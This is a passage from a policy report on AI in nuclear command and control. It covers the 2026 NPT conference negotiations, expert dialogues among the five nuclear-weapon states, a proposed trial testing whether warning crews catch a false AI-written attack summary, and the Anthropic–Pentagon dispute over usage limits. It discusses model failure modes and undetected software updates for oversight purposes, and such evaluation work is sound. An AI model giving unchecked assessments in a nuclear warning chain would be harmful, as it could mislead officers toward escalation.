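InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. Elbahtimy's (2026) analysis of the third revision, *One Day To Go*, refers more vaguely to "states reluctant to commit", so others may have been uneasy too. Russia had just promised "decisive human involvement" in its own report to the conference, so it apparently objected less to the principle than to a shared commitment. The phrase "risks and benefits" also addresses the complaint that the three Western states had made about resolution 80/23.

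AI did not cause the conference to fail. Diplomats quoted anonymously in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the United States insisted on a line that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it. Viet never put the text forward for adoption. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons. Adopting the last draft would have changed little, since it offered only discussions of unnamed technologies.

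Another proposal in the drafts would have done more to help states without nuclear weapons take part. The third revision would have given each of the five nuclear-weapon states a session at every review conference in which other states could question it about its national report. The UN disarmament office would have collected and circulated the questions in advance. Elbahtimy calls this the most concrete element of the draft and adds that the five had been reluctant to accept such a procedure.

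On the last day of the 2026 review conference, the United States proposed saving the section on strengthening the review process as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. Russia and China objected to taking one part out of the package, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The proposal failed, but it suggests that at least one of the five could accept a stronger review process. The next review conference is not until 2031, but a working paper for the 2026 conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), called for the five to report on disarmament at a preparatory meeting in 2028, which would be an earlier opportunity to ask about AI.

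### Autumn 2026

In October 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This commitment would probably require little change from India. In *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon. It is unconfirmed whether the committee also voted on a successor to resolution 80/23.

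The companion resolution provided for informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva during 2026. Klare reports that they were to last three days and that the UN disarmament office would summarise them for the Assembly. The exchanges would be a good place to pursue Pakistan's complaint about dangers beyond NC3.

The parties to the TPNW also took up the subject at their first review conference, in New York. On 4 December 2026 they called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned about AI in early warning as well as in command. The treaty has 75 parties, and another 72 countries attended as signatories or observers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

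### Questions, definitions and a place to meet

Non-nuclear-weapon states can ask the five about AI without the lost procedure. A group of them could send all five the same short list of questions before the 2028 meeting and publish the answers side by side. The questions would have to be specific enough that a state could not answer them with a general promise.

| Question | An answer that reveals little | An answer others could compare |
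|---|---|---|
| Which nuclear functions may AI not perform? | A human makes the final decision | A list, such as issuing a warning or altering a launch order |
| Can officers check an AI warning without using the AI? | Our officers are highly trained | At least one sensor always reports to them directly |
| Who approves a new use of AI? | Existing procedures apply | A named office, and whether anyone independent reviews its decisions |
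| What has changed since your last report? | Our policy is the same | The functions added to the list or removed from it |

None of these answers would reveal how to attack a command system. The last question becomes more useful each time states ask it, because they can compare the new answer with earlier ones. If a government quietly removed "issuing a warning" from its list, other states could notice the change and ask why.

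Outsiders could also draft definitions. They are handicapped by not knowing how the five's systems work, but defining "human control" does not require secret information. They could take a few hypothetical cases, such as the unchecked AI-written attack assessment, and say publicly whether they think a human was in control. The five could then correct a text instead of starting from nothing. A drafting group would be more persuasive if it included both American allies and supporters of the ban treaty, since the five could not easily dismiss it as one camp. Switzerland would be an obvious candidate to lead it, since at the 2026 conference it was prominent in a coalition that wanted a standard framework for reducing nuclear risks.

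States without nuclear weapons already host some of the talks, for example in Dubai and Geneva. A standing offer of a venue would give the five one less thing to argue about before each meeting. A host usually does not take part in the talks, but it could offer to bring in technical experts or run an exercise with simulated warnings.

### What allies can ask in private

Allies can ask questions that would go unanswered in a public forum. All NATO members except France belong to the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group, and South Korea has had a similar consultative group with the United States since 2023. Denmark could ask whether software interprets data from the Greenland radar before any officer sees it. Canada has even better access, because its officers work in NORAD. If a new program there combined all the sensor data into one assessment, those officers could insist on still seeing the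 separate readings.

Their answers would usually be secret, so they would do little to reassure China, Russia or the rest of the NPT's members. Allies also depend on American protection and may not want to press hard. At the review conference, several NATO members defended stationing American weapons in Europe, and Canada called an American proposal for talks among the five "historic". The Arms Control Association considered this hyperbole because the proposal seemed to add little to the existing P5 process.

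Japan shows that an ally can take a more independent position in public. Each year it leads a General Assembly resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons. In October 2026 the disarmament committee passed it with 150 votes, although the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). A paragraph on human control in Japan's text might win support from some of the allies that abstained on resolution 80/23. It would be less likely to win support from China and Russia, which voted against the 2026 text.

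### Regional statements

Regional groups can ask about dangers that a global text would omit. South-East Asian governments could ask China and the United States how each would report an accident involving an uncrewed vessel in the South China Sea. Latin America has been a nuclear-weapon-free zone since the 1960s, and all five nuclear-weapon states have promised not to use nuclear weapons against its members. Those members could ask whether software that proposes targets accounts for this promise.

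At a forum before the ban treaty's conference, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto already raised technical concerns. He said that governments now have to follow the behaviour of complex systems as well as one another's intentions, and warned that fast AI could leave less time to calm a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). A regional statement that turned such concerns into two or three questions would be harder to ignore than a general expression of alarm.

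### Does public pressure make the five more defensive?

Public demands could make the five less willing to talk. Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, expects sensitive subjects such as AI in nuclear command to meet resistance and even backlash at NPT meetings. Events since then give this prediction some support. Three governments that had promised human control voted against an Assembly text calling for it, and the NPT conference dropped language that would have applied the principle to all five. A government that has voted against one text may also find it awkward to accept a similar one later.

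The argument for asking the five to explain themselves is that they have little reason to do so otherwise, and the timing of past statements supports it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States published their 2022 promise three days before an NPT review conference. Russia made its commitment in its report for the next one, about three months after voting against resolution 80/23. India abstained on that resolution and then stated the principle in the committee that had sent the resolution to the Assembly. This doesn't prove that pressure caused the statements, but governments seem more likely to make them when they are about to face an audience that expects them.

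Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, claimed a similar effect for the ban treaty's conference. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened compensation for victims of its own. The timing suggests a link, but both governments may have acted for domestic reasons. Compensating people for past tests also requires no disclosure about current command systems, so it is only weak evidence that pressure would work on AI policy.

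Pressure has so far produced national statements but no text that all five accept. States without nuclear weapons would therefore probably achieve more by asking each of the five for a separate written answer than by demanding joint wording. They could negotiate joint wording in private, starting from the 2022 promise, which three of the five cannot easily reject.

Alvira suggests beginning with a less sensitive use of AI, in the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections to check that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons. This would give diplomats practice in asking how people check a program's output, and few governments would object. But it would not reveal anything about how the five handle warnings of an attack. If diplomats finished that work before asking about nuclear command, they could easily be too late for the 2028 meeting.

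## How can scientists, civil society and AI companies help to evaluate the risks?

Few people know enough about both AI models and nuclear command to judge how a model would behave in a warning centre. Researchers who study how models fail have rarely worked in one, and the officers who have are not allowed to describe it to them. In July 2026, 20 specialists from fields including physics, computer science, law and industry met in Rome to discuss the problem. Pugwash, which has brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957, summarised the meeting in *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*. The specialists found gaps in knowledge among both AI companies and governments.

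People who know little about an AI system can trust it too little as well as too much. In the 2023 study by Wehsener and colleagues, policymakers knew so little about AI that they could not identify ways to evaluate it. Players in a tabletop exercise had more confidence in human advisers than in software, the reverse of automation bias. The researchers thought this distrust might eventually fade because automated systems already do much of the work in intelligence and surveillance. But an officer who trusts a program out of habit still doesn't know how often it is wrong.

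### Experts from the five states

Experts from all five states have discussed AI in nuclear command through the Normandy P5 Initiative, convened by the Strategic Foresight Group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss-based foundation. The organisers held one session on the subject in December 2023 and devoted the following year to it.

Experts met online in June 2024. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) lists their explanations for the five governments' caution about discussing AI: confidentiality, competition, a belief that the technology was immature, and even denial that it carried any risk. The experts wanted the five leaders to declare that humans would remain responsible for nuclear decisions. They also suggested research into privacy-enhancing technology, which might let rivals share some data without exposing the rest.

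The next meeting, in Geneva that December, included political leaders, military officials and AI specialists from the five countries, according to Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024). Participants proposed regular audits, international testing standards and new entries on AI in the P5 glossary. They also wanted the official P5 process to assign the subject to its recently established experts' track.

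Two accounts of that meeting, published two days apart in February 2025, disagree about the use of neural networks. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) includes among the experts' observations keeping neural networks out of all military systems, especially nuclear ones. The brief by the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group would allow "probabilistic AI", which normally includes neural networks, to detect threats if officers had a second source of information. The Geneva text would therefore forbid a deep-learning program that interprets radar data, while the brief would permit it on that condition.

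The convenors acknowledged that the experts disagreed and that the summary was not a consensus document. But a government reading it cannot tell whether one expert wanted the ban or nearly all did. An anonymous count of how many experts supported each recommendation would have made the results much more useful.

The organisers called the December meeting the concluding roundtable, and there is no public record of a later one on this subject. They had consulted the five states' disarmament ambassadors, so the governments at least had a chance to hear the proposals, but there is no public sign that any of the five has acted on the ideas for the glossary or the experts' track. By August 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group had moved on to a broader report on extreme AI risks. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Can Wisdom Triumph Over Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) describes the debate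 where the group launched it.

The European Leadership Network held confidential dialogues among experts from the nuclear-weapon states, and Saltini drew on them for her 2023 report. The network presented the findings at events in the United States and Vienna, but no government has announced the moratorium she recommended.

### From principles to specific options

Later projects have tried to produce measures that officials could adopt. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The partners consider earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot". They plan to write a list of policy options, test them in tabletop exercises set in the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association uses "firebreaks"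 to mean automated barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

The partners have so far described the project's aims and stages but no results. Starting with the United States makes sense because outsiders know most about its procedures. But a policy designed around American command might not suit China's, and Chinese officials might dismiss it as an American idea. The partners could reduce both risks by consulting specialists on the other four states before they settle the menu.

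The Institute for Security and Technology has closer links to the military. Its *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) describes a project whose executive committee includes representatives of the Pentagon, Strategic Command and industry. The project's four working groups and other participants, 83 people in all, met in Washington in May 2026. The groups planned to deliver recommendations by the end of the year.

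Officials who help to shape a proposal are more likely to use it. However, the same committee will comment on whether the recommendations are practical, and its members could discourage any that their employers would dislike. The institute could guard against this by publishing the working groups' drafts alongside the final text.

### The Nobel laureates' assembly

From 14 to 16 July 2026, more than 200 people met at Castel Gandolfo, the Pope's summer residence, to discuss AI and nuclear war. About 30 were Nobel laureates or representatives of prize-winning organisations, according to IPS Noticias' *De la era nuclear a la era de la IA* (2026). *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also attended. An assembly in Chicago a year earlier was much smaller, with about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts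 (Nobel Laureate Assembly, 2025).

*Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration by participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, rejects any automated system that makes the final decision to launch. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, and for fail-safe reviews in the nuclear-armed states. "Reckless" is a poor legal standard without a definition, because every government will consider its own use of AI careful. The declaration could have named a particular practice, such as letting a single model interpret the data from every sensor.

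They also wanted AI developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be liable if the models do not follow them. Liability might make companies more careful about faults that cause smaller accidents. It would do little to deter them from contributing to a nuclear war, because there might be no courts left afterward to award damages.

There is no public sign that any government has taken up the proposed treaty. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration "a useful starting point" and said its value would depend on governments turning its principles into rules.

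### How a joint evaluation could work

Outsiders do not need access to a real nuclear system to study many of the ways AI might mislead an officer. They could build an unclassified imitation of a warning centre, with invented sensors and an invented country, and invite people to find its faults. The imitation could not show how often a real system fails, but it would be better for comparing two arrangements, such as showing officers raw sensor readings and withholding them.

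Experts in each of the five states could also work through the same crisis scenario and compare where they would want a person to step in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) includes an exercise that the institute used with more than 60 officials, technologists and civil-society representatives at a workshop in Washington in April 2025. If a five-state exercise included a language model, the organisers would have to check the translations carefully, because some models give different nuclear advice in different languages.

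Independent reviewers with security clearances could examine the real system, and their government could publish the test methods but not the results.

These designs work best together. Suppose specialists from the five states want to know whether officers are more likely to catch an error in an AI-written attack assessment if they can also see the separate sensor readings.

A university in a non-nuclear-weapon state hosts the trial. Former warning officers help to write a realistic checklist, which their governments review for secrets. An AI company supplies a language model and promises not to change it during the trial. The organisers publish the question and the scoring rules before anyone takes part, so they cannot adjust either to suit the results.

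They recruit 120 two-person crews, and each crew assesses ten simulated alerts, some of them attacks and some harmless. In one harmless case, the model's summary includes a false report that a radar has confirmed an attack. All the crews can telephone the imaginary radar site, but only half of them have its readings on their screens.

Suppose 75% of the crews with the readings reject the false summary, compared with 50% of the crews without them. With 60 crews in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5/60 + 0.75 × 0.25/60) ≈ 8.5 percentage points. The 25-point gap is almost three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The organisers must also count how often crews dismiss real attacks, since a crew that rejected every warning would otherwise get a perfect score.

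Each government then repeats the trial in secret with its own crews and software, on equipment separate from the live system. It writes new false summaries, because crews could have studied the published ones. Cleared reviewers from outside the nuclear command watch the trial and examine the scores.

| Material | Public and the other four governments | Company that supplied the model | Cleared reviewers |
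|---|---|---|---|
| Question, method and scoring rules | Yes, before the trial | Yes | Yes |
| False summaries from the open trial | Afterwards, except any that could help an attacker | Yes, afterwards | Yes |
| Results of the open trial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A state's own software and its crews' scores | No | Only faults in its own model, without nuclear details | Yes |
| Final statement on the secret test | Yes | Yes | Yes, and they sign it |

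The final statement gives the date, the method and whether the reviewers saw everything they requested. It also includes a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code calculated from the program's files that reveals nothing useful about them. At the next review, the reviewers can check whether the software in service still produces the same code. This would help them detect "silent" updates, a danger raised at the Pugwash workshop, which change a system without its users' knowledge.

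A rival would still have to trust the reviewers, and a government that failed its own test could publish the same statement as one that passed. The open trial would be useful anyway, because if it showed that crews need the separate readings, every government would have a selfish reason to provide them, even if it didn't believe the others' statements.

### What AI companies know and what they sell

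AI companies hold much of the evidence on how their models fail, including unpublished test results. They also know when a model is about to change. An independent team could simulate a warning task fairly well without a company's help, but it would struggle to explain why the model made a particular mistake.

AI companies sell to defence ministries. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and Google, OpenAI and xAI also have contracts to supply models to the US military. A company that discloses a serious fault in its models could lose business to a rival that does not disclose its own.

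A hypothetical missile attack came up in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, though the dispute was not about who may launch nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), by mid-February the Pentagon was pressing four AI companies to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had written these limits into its contracts and built safeguards into its models.

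*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) includes a defence official's account of a January meeting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, reportedly asked whether the military could use Anthropic's Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. The official characterised Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let Claude support missile defence.

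Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates the exchange to early December and mentions hypersonic missiles but does not specify nuclear warheads. The two reports may describe separate conversations, or their sources may remember one conversation differently. According to SecurityWeek, Michael later gave his own example, in which a Chinese hypersonic missile left the United States 90 seconds to respond.

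Neither side in the dispute proposed letting Claude order a nuclear strike, and a senior defence official said at the time that the department's policy was still to have a human in the loop on all decisions about using nuclear weapons. But software that helps to intercept missiles must first recognise them, which is also a large part of attack assessment. If it mistakes a harmless object for a missile, the military might waste an interceptor, but the same mistake could contribute to retaliation if it reaches the officers who brief the President. An exception for missile defence should therefore specify who else may receive the software's assessment.

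American law does not clearly require a person to check an AI's warning, so a contract that allowed "all lawful purposes" would leave the human role to government policy, which a later administration could change. A supplier could ask for a clause that required an independent check, and it could design the product accordingly.

The case against giving companies this power is also strong. Michael argued that the government should have the final say over how the military uses technology, and it is hard to see why unelected executives should set a country's nuclear policy. The companies' limits also may not last. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept its terms, which xAI had already accepted for classified work. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. Some Google and OpenAI employees supported Amodei in an open letter quoted by Fortune,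 claiming that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies.

AI companies could probably do more for nuclear safety by sharing evidence of how their models fail than by restricting use through their terms. A government can replace a supplier that refuses a contract, but it still needs to know how the new supplier's model fails. Amodei's statement that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons deserves some weight because it put a large contract at risk. However, it is a company's judgement of its own product, and it may have helped the company recruit staff. Independent evaluators would need to see the model outputs behind such a claim to check it.

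The Pugwash workshop mentioned a global industry association for AI safety. Such a body could collect reports of failures without naming the company, so that no company lost business for being honest. American aviation has had a similar system since 1976, in which pilots can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them.

### Objections, and what Pugwash achieved

In the open trial, outsiders could test only imaginary systems, as defence officials may point out, so governments would have to repeat it in secret. Secrecy is less of an obstacle to studying how people respond to machine advice, because a tired officer in a simulated warning centre has many of the same weaknesses as one in a real centre.

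Experts in some of the five states can speak more freely than those in others. An American professor can publish harsh criticism of Strategic Command. In 2024 Russian courts sentenced two specialists in hypersonic flight, Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, to 14 and 15 years in prison for treason, although colleagues had protested that the scientists' institute checked their published work for secrets. A Russian or Chinese participant in a joint study would have good reason to say little about command systems at home. The published findings could then mostly concern American weaknesses, which would make Washington less willing to take part. Basing the study on an invented country would help, because participants would not have to describe their own country's systems.

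Much of the research also depends on a few funders. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, supported the Geneva roundtables and co-wrote the brief that followed. It also funded the workshop behind the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 report and was a partner in a second workshop in February 2026, which the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises. The State Department paid for Saltini's project and the study by Wehsener and colleagues. The Carnegie Corporation funds Firebreaks, and Longview Philanthropy supports the Institute for Security and Technology's current work, according to the institute's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025).

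These groups disclose their funders, and projects with different funders have reached similar conclusions about human oversight. But the projects draw on some of the same people. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, for example, spoke at Castel Gandolfo and belongs to one of the institute's working groups. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had been entirely separate. Publishing the methods before the results, as in the trial above, would make it harder for a funder or an organiser to influence the findings.

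The most discouraging objection is that governments will listen and change nothing, and the record since 2023 gives it some support. The Pugwash conferences have a longer record. The first was held in Pugwash, Canada, in 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear war. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it, but his sympathy for Moscow later embarrassed the organisers, and they looked for money elsewhere.

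In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London suggested placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors in each other's countries to help police a ban on nuclear tests. Three months later, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory. But the two governments could not agree on inspections, so the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests and the detectors were not needed.

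Pugwash probably also helped to change Soviet thinking about missile defence. From 1964, American participants argued that defences would push both countries to build more missiles. Many Soviet officials found this absurd, and Premier Alexei Kosygin still argued for missile defence when he met President Lyndon Johnson in 1967. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit such systems. Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign, including the cost of defences and the American lead in technology, so nobody can say how much the scientists contributed.

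Soviet scientists could attend Pugwash meetings only with official approval, which limited what they could say but gave them access to people in power when they returned. Experts from China and Russia may be in a similar position today. Pugwash also gave governments a specific device to consider in 1962, whereas recent meetings have mostly produced principles and long lists of measures, without tests to show which ones work.
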